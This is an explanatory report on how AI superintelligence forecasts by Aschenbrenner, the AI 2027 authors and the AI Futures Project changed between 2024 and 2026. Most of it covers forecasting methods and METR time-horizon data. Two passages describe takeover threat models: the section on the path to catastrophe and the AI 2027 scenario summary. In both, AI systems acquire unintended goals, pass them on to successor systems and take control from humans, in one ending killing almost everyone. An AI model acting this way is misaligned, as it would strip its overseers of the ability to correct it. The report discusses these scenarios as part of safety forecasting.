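# How proponents revised near-term superintelligence forecasts from 2024 to 2026

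## What the forecasts predict and how their dates can move

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between 2024 and 2026, a small group of forecasters publicly argued that it might arrive by the end of the decade. The best known of them changed their dates several times, first to later years and then back to earlier ones. Many of these forecasters also think that superintelligence could kill or disempower humanity, so people well outside forecasting circles paid attention to the dates.

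The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The group's forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and most of the forecasts used its measurements.

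### The milestones

Much of the public argument is about "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which means roughly an AI about as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The term is too loose to put a date on. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which sets out the forecasting model the group released that December, keeps "AGI" as a vague name for a whole bundle of milestones and defines the members of the bundle separately. They run roughly from easiest to hardest:

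| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone matches the company's human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | The somewhat stronger coding milestone of the April 2025 forecast | The AI matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, each 30 times faster and copied 30 times |
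| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The AI passes the AC test and, using 1% of the computing power, picks and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up of top researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
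| ASI | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

When the group draws a graph of its "AGI" dates, it means TED-AI.

The forecast date for one milestone is a poor guide to the date for another. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics' median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, although the two sound like nearly the same event. One person's forecasts can also differ by milestone, though by less. Around the start of 2026, Lifland gave even odds of AC by mid-2032 and of TED-AI by January 2035. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 but gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance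 of arriving before 2028. A headline could fairly describe either of these last two forecasts as "AI experts' prediction for 2027".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "timelines" can refer to the time until a system exists, until it changes the physical world, until humans can no longer alter the outcome, until AI visibly takes charge, or until everyone is dead. These events may be years apart in a single scenario. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes in 2027, and in the darker of the two endings the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

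### A forecast is a spread of dates

None of these forecasters claims to know the year. Each spreads probability over many years and then quotes one or two summary numbers. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031–2039 (average 2035) | 20% | 85% |
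| 2040–2060 (average 2050) | 15% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived, falls in 2029. The mean, which weights every year by its probability, is between 2032 and 2033 because a few very late possibilities pull it up. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed, and AI forecasts nearly always have it because the milestone can arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past.

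The most likely year and the median can also move separately. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability from 2028 to the 2030s, the most likely year is still 2027, but the median moves to 2030. Real forecasts can be far more lopsided than this invented one. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC had a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

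AI Futures Project's dates have moved later, but by less than newspaper headlines suggested. After publishing their AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the December 2025 model came out, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared that old mode with a figure the new model produced from median settings, and reported the gap as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these are two different statistics. The papers had also mistaken Lifland's settings, then the website's default, for Kokotajlo's view. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

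### Four measures of progress

Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times the successful attempts, falling back on estimates for some tasks. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate. In simplified form, an AI with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task that takes a human time *t* with probability

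1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* this gives one half. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an AI with "an eight-hour horizon" at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%. Anyone quoting a horizon needs to give the reliability too.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

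METR's first study of the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if each takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, and the horizon would be infinite after five years. In episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland defends some version of superexponential growth. An AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is coming, the curve must bend upward at some point. When and how sharply it bends is mostly a matter of judgement, which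 Lifland calls one of the method's biggest limitations.

Time horizons have other limitations. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. Estimates also became less precise as models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

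METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A harsher critic, Naam (2026), calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its internal work. That is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a description of office work, but a weaker objection to using the trend to gauge the speed of progress.

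Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains on three times as much computing power, and better algorithms get the same result from half as much, its effective compute rises sixfold. The AI Futures Project plots time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar dates. A trend plotted against dates would miss a possible slowdown in chip supply, investment or hiring, and a possible speedup from AI help with research.

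Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. With a coding uplift of 2, engineers write in one week what used to take two. An uplift of 1 means no help, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate uplift minus one. Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by less. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI doubles its speed, the project takes 80% as long as before, an overall speed-up of only 1.25. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff do not supply. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress as much more significant than staff who are 1.7 times as productive. Self-reports of uplift are weak evidence, since an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

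Takeoff is the period from automated coding or research to superintelligence. In *AI 2027* it lasts about a year. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. A forecaster can therefore expect automated coding soon and superintelligence much later, but Lifland thinks early automated coding makes a fast takeoff more likely, because if coding turns out to need little further progress, the remaining steps probably need little as well.

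### From more computing power to catastrophe

These forecasters share the same basic reasoning. Companies buy more computing power and researchers find better algorithms, so effective compute grows and AI improves, especially at coding. Eventually AI does all the coding. Experiments then take less time to set up, but people still choose which ones to run and draw conclusions from the results. Skill at both is called research taste. Once AI matches the top human researchers in research taste, the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and no longer needs human researchers.

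From there, AI improves AI in a loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into stages: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI. The main question is whether each cycle would be faster than the last if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. It might not be, because ideas get harder to find and even a million AI researchers may have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Davidson thinks that progress in late 2026 had already ruled out the strongest version of the chip argument, but that the shortage could still slow progress later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the outcomes range from superintelligence within months of a SAR to an explosion that dies down until more computing power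 arrives.

The final step concerns the AI's goals. If the systems doing the research have picked up goals that their makers did not intend, they can build successors that share those goals, as Lifland explains in the AXRP interview. Companies and governments will hand these systems more and more control because they are so capable. By the time anyone notices the unintended goals, people may lack the power to take that control back. The overall risk is the chance that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do.

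### Why a date changes

A forecast date can move because of new data, a corrected model, or a change in the forecast's definitions or conditions. Only new data reflects developments in AI since the last forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of new data. Newly tested models stayed on the fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also made a judgement call, lowering the 80% horizon that AC would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

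Correcting a forecasting model can move its dates more than new evidence does. The model behind *AI 2027* left out diminishing returns, so it implied that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software progress would permanently run twice as fast. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model dates for coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because it fixed problems of this kind. The group wrote that these improvements changed its views more than the new evidence had.

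The same release also changed the definitions. AC replaced SC as the headline milestone and has a lower efficiency requirement. SAR kept its name but became easier to reach. Under the old definition, it had to match a company's best researchers sped up 30 times and 30 times as numerous, but now it only has to match the best researchers. An easier definition brings the forecast date forward even without new evidence about AI, so SAR forecasts made in April 2025 and in 2026 are for different levels of capability.

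A forecast's date also depends on its conditions, which are the easiest to overlook. Until August 2026, the group had not settled whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and its members had made different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues then decided that their dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 25% chance of a government slowdown that would rule it out. The chance that it actually happens by then is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. Dropping the assumption therefore moves the median from before the end of 2028 to after it, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

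## 2024: the first detailed arguments for AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length series of essays. He predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. Others had given dates that early, but Aschenbrenner also published the calculation behind his, with numbers for most of the inputs, so that readers could check it.

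He did not give a probability for AGI by 2027. He called it "strikingly plausible" in one place and wrote that "we are on course" for it in another. His definition of AGI also varied. He mostly meant an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to the SAR milestone, but he also wrote that such systems could automate basically every job that people can do remotely, which is closer to TED-AI.

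### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts the OOMs of effective compute between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He then estimates how many more would follow by the end of 2027 and asks what another increase of that size would bring. Half an OOM a year is growth of about 3.2 times a year. Multiplying growth factors means adding their OOMs, so two trends of half an OOM a year together make one OOM, or tenfold growth, a year.

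The first input is training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Aschenbrenner treated this as an increase of 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. This was faster than the long-run trend of about half an OOM a year, because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a one-off move from a small experiment to a whole data centre. He thought 2 more OOMs were very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 were plausible if someone spent $100 billion or more.

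Better algorithms are the second input. The best data came from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given score on the ImageNet benchmark fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch found a similar but less certain rate for language models. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs, but Aschenbrenner counts only 1 to 2 between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training in 2022. For the years after GPT-4, he estimates 1 to 3, with a best guess of 2.

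| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs (best guess about 5) |
| Other gains, not in the sum | Raw text predictor to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

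Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is a little generous. With 2 OOMs from algorithms, it needs 3 from computing power, which is the top of his range. In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he puts the cluster for that third OOM in about 2028. His two trend rates over four years add up to 4 OOMs, and the low end of his range for the total, 3 OOMs, falls well short of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One missing OOM is only about a year of progress on these trends, so it hardly affects a forecast of AGI "this decade" but matters more to a forecast of AGI by 2027.

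The table's last row covers what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, a model does much better at mathematics if it can work through a problem step by step, a gain he estimated as equivalent to increasing effective compute more than 10 times. On a set of METR's agent tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% at release and nearly 40% after further training and with better tools. He thought the gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as those from the other two inputs, but he could not put them on the same scale.

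Aschenbrenner expected three more such changes by 2027. Models would absorb a company's documents and history as a new employee does, operate a computer as a person does, and think for much longer. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. An earlier study of the board game Hex had found that 1.2 OOMs more computing power during play was equivalent to about 1 OOM more in training. If the same ratio held for language models, which Aschenbrenner acknowledged was a big assumption, 4 OOMs more thinking would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs more training, or roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

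Researchers had measured the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency, though the efficiency estimates were less certain for language models. Those measurements couldn't show how long the growth would last. Labs were running out of internet text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a cleaned-up copy of the largest public web archive held about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that this shortage would stall progress. He bet that it would not, partly because deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle and partly because insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were confident.

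Aschenbrenner also relied on judgement to convert compute into ability, and his conclusion depends most on this step. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size would produce a model better than a PhD. He concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed", and school years are not a unit of measurement for a model's ability. GPT-4 could pass most high-school exams but could not carry a project through a single working day, so getting from a good student to a working researcher depended heavily on unhobbling, which he had been unable to quantify.

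In an addendum to the chapter, he explained why he concentrated so much probability on one decade, which he had once considered a fallacy. He argued that a forecaster who does not know how much effective compute AGI needs should spread that uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) rather than years. He estimated that effective compute would grow by more than 10 OOMs during the 2020s. After that, growth would slow sharply, because nobody could afford clusters costing much more than $1 trillion, chip designers would have finished specialising their chips for AI, and most of the talent would already work in the field. If AGI did not come in the next five to ten years, it might be a long way off. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the median year but thought the most likely single year had to be late in the decade.

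### From automated researchers to superintelligence

In the second step, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated how many copies of an AI that can do AI research a lab could run. He expected the industry to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. At $1 per chip per hour, and at the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, those chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the output would equal the thinking of about 200 million people. Reserving half of the chips for experiments would leave 100 million. The calculation assumes that a researcher-level AI would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. He had some grounds for this, since GPT-4 had launched at about the price of GPT-3.

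A leading lab then had a few hundred researchers. Aschenbrenner's argument needed a millionfold increase in research labour to speed up research only tenfold. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress is five orders of magnitude. If automated researchers made that much progress in one year, the result would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from human level.

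Aschenbrenner thought the most important bottleneck was computing power for experiments, but he argued that automated researchers would waste less of it. Colleagues at AI labs had told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10, and an AI that had studied every past experiment might predict many results without running new ones. His friend James Bradbury had objected that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to frontier progress, apparently because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replied that few of them worked on the right problems or knew the labs' methods, and that Google DeepMind was not far ahead of OpenAI despite rumours that it had far more compute for experiments. These arguments are plausible, but the evidence on both sides was anecdote and rumour.

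Another bottleneck is the part of research that AI cannot yet do. Even if AI did 70% of the work instantly, research would go only 3.3 times faster. Aschenbrenner accepted this and drew up a slower schedule, in which AI would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27 and by 3 times or more in 2027–28, and superintelligence would follow in 2028–29. On his faster schedule, AGI would arrive in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028.

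The last objection Aschenbrenner took seriously was that ideas get harder to find, so a burst of progress might die out. By his rough calculation, algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while a leading lab's research staff had grown perhaps 10 times. If algorithms that are 100 times better let a lab run 100 times as many AI researchers, and the next hundredfold gain needs only 10 times as many, the process speeds itself up. But on his own trend, training compute also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and some of the algorithmic progress may have come from the extra experiments. An explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth in compute. He added that the process need not sustain itself forever, since a single millionfold boost in labour might be enough for several orders of magnitude of progress before it faded.

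### Kokotajlo and Lifland before 2025

Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 well before Aschenbrenner published. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that stops before AGI. In it, chatbots become popular, companies build agents out of language models, propagandists adopt AI, and AI assistants mature in 2026. The forecast was very good in outline but too slow in places. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, whereas Meta announced a system that played at about that level in November 2022.

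His AGI median had already moved much earlier by then. According to the AI Futures Project's later record of its members' forecasts, it was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there through 2024. Lifland's median moved more gradually, from around 2060 in 2021 to the late 2030s at the start of 2024 and the early 2030s by the end of that year. The gap between the two men roughly halved in 2024, entirely because Lifland's median moved earlier.

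These medians were overall judgements, and neither man had yet published a model like the one behind *AI 2027*. Well-informed people looking at the same trends disagreed widely. In a published discussion in November 2023, Kokotajlo gave a median of four years until AI could do 99% of existing remote jobs, Ajeya Cotra gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40.

### How Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out

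Many of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions were about money, hardware and test scores, and most of those held up. In a New Yorker profile of November 2026, Stephen Witt listed four predictions: spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027, Chinese spies would target AI companies, traditional software firms would struggle, and AI would outperform PhDs at intellectual tasks. "All this has occurred," Witt wrote (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). Spending apparently grew faster than Aschenbrenner expected, since he had forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide for 2026 and $1 trillion, which is close to the US defence budget, for 2027.

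The clearest test of ability was GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60% and PhDs in the relevant field about 80%, and Aschenbrenner expected "the next generation or two" of models to beat the benchmark. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and estimates that this took about 18 months. Aschenbrenner was also right that electricity would hold back data centres more than chips would. Dubach notes that lead times for large gas turbines had reached six years by May 2026. Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would benefit from thinking for longer was soon confirmed, when OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024.

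Some growth was slower than Aschenbrenner projected. Extrapolating from OpenAI's early sales, he expected its annualised revenue to reach $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, but OpenAI reported that figure in June 2025. His trend line implied that the largest training runs in mid-2025 would use about 300,000 top-end chips, but the largest known runs used between 100,000 and 150,000.

Aschenbrenner was wrong about open models, which he expected to fall behind as labs stopped publishing their methods. In June 2026, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded this as the one clear miss among his eight major predictions, with three on track, two open and two too early to judge. The miss weakens his geopolitical argument, which relied on a few American labs holding secrets worth guarding. He also warned that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within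 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That prediction is harder to score because outsiders cannot easily tell what was stolen. Witt says spies have targeted the labs, but this does not show that key breakthroughs leaked.

This record is better evidence for the trends than for the conclusion Aschenbrenner drew from them. A forecaster could have predicted the spending, the power shortage and the GPQA scores correctly and still doubted that they would lead to an automated AI researcher. That prediction does not reach its deadline until the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund with large bets on AI, has kept to his dates. According to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026), his November 2026 letter to investors forecast superintelligence in 2028. The faster of his two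 original schedules gave the same year.

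## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario and the model behind it

Aschenbrenner had measured the inputs to AI progress, but he predicted future capabilities by comparing AI systems to students at different school years. In March 2025 METR published its time-horizon trend, which measured what AI systems could do. *AI 2027* appeared about two weeks later, and its dates relied heavily on that trend.

### The scenario

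Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. In mid-2025 the public gets its first AI agents, which can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while specialised coding agents save programmers hours or even days. OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres and trains a model, Agent-1, with about 200 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Later versions do more and more of the company's research, and a race with China develops. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December.

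The story splits in two when staff find signs that Agent-4, the AI researcher, has goals they did not intend. In the "race" ending the company keeps using it, and its successors eventually take control from humans. In the "slowdown" ending the company shelves Agent-4 and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control of the superintelligence that follows. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They recommended neither and compared the exercise to US military war games about an invasion of Taiwan.

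### Extending METR's trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains why the AI 2027 authors thought a superhuman coder (SC) could arrive by 2027. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the document and supplied its own estimates. The forecasters used two models and assumed in both that there would be no war, other large catastrophe or deliberate slowdown.

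The first model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches the level a superhuman coder (SC) would need. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start", though it acknowledges that critics had accused the group of relying too heavily on straight lines. In March 2025, the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. METR's long-run trend showed this horizon doubling every seven months, but the few results since 2024 gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and a separate coding benchmark gave 2.5. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9.

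The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon an SC would need. Lifland thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects could automate real coding work. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's tasks because those tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were competent but often new to the code. On real problems in METR's own code, such newcomers had taken 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. He pointed out that METR's human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might do much of the work long before its horizon reached years.

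Lifland's central figures give a simple extrapolation. The model counts working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so ten years is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend gets there in 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it needs only

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months.

The model then adds four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough to count as an SC, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than the public does. Counting from 1 April 2025, the SC arrives in August 2031 if every doubling takes the same time, and in July 2028 if each takes less time than the last. The superexponential assumption alone therefore brings the date forward by three years. The assumption matters less with Jurkovic's lower threshold, which is only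 ten doublings away and takes 45 months with constant doubling times and 29 with shrinking ones.

Lifland gave a probability of 45% to shrinking doubling times, 45% to constant ones and 10% to lengthening ones. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. Their reasons for expecting the times to shrink included the faster trend since 2024 and the fact that people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. They were unsure whether the same would be true of AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

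### Help from AI along the way

The dates above assume that AI does nothing to speed up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress about 10% faster, a multiplier of 1.1. In the model, this multiplier rises with progress towards an SC. Lifland's central estimate of its value when an SC arrives was 8.5, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the model treats as half of AI progress. The other half, computing power, grows at the same pace as before.

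Lifland meant the gain over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to an SC the multiplier would then be 1.87, and AI progress as a whole would run about 1.4 times as fast as without AI help. But the code grew the whole multiplier exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point and doubles the overall pace. Putting Lifland's central figures through both versions gives these dates for an SC:

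| | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | August 2031 | July 2028 |
| Help from AI, as Lifland intended | May 2029 | May 2027 |
| Help from AI, as the code had it | July 2028 | December 2026 |

The real model ran thousands of simulations, drawing most inputs from a range. With Lifland's settings, its median was August 2027, which falls between the two dates in the bottom row. An SC in early 2027 therefore required both a bending curve and a lot of help from AI. METR's data only weakly supported the bend, and the 8.5 was a guess about a system that did not yet exist.

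### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research-engineering tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 on the five tasks the forecasters used, when it could make many attempts and keep the best. The median human expert scored 0.66 after eight hours. The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave a saturation date in 2026, and each forecaster then adjusted that date by judgement.

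An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't replace a company's engineers. Its tasks last hours, involve little code and come with a score the AI can check at any time. The forecasters listed what was missing and estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 rate of progress:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
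| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation then shortened these totals by the same kind of AI speed-up as in the first model.

The forecasters disagreed most where they had little or no data, and nearly agreed about month-long tasks, for which they had METR's trend. One disagreement was about how well AI would work with poor feedback. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. An AI that depends so much on a running score might do badly without one. Lifland thought that an AI able to handle huge coding projects would already have learned to cope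 with poor feedback. He also admitted that AI's progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected.

### The authors' own dates

The forecasters gave these medians for an SC, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | August 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
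| Gaps model | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Everything considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Kokotajlo's median was 2028. All four medians were about one to six years later than the scenario's date of March 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

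Lifland's overall median was more than a year later than his preferred model's output because he thought the factors the models left out were more likely to delay an SC than to hasten it. FutureSearch's forecasters also added about a year to their modelled date. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, they explain that governments might intervene, a crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan might cause delays, and AI companies might stumble or prioritise other goals over automating coding.

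The scenario's date was defensible as one of the most likely single years. With Lifland's settings, the most likely year was 2027 in the gaps model and 2026 in the time-horizon model. But FutureSearch's forecasters had put their names to a document whose main scenario came six years before their median forecast.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long superintelligence would then take if training compute did not increase. For each step, they estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI help, then divide that time by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software improvements.

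| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Model's median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

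The superintelligent AI researcher, an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research, is a milestone between SAR and ASI. Reaching it from a SAR would take humans alone 19 years, but the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 along the way, so the step lasts less than four months. On these central figures, about 118 years' worth of human research takes a little over a year.

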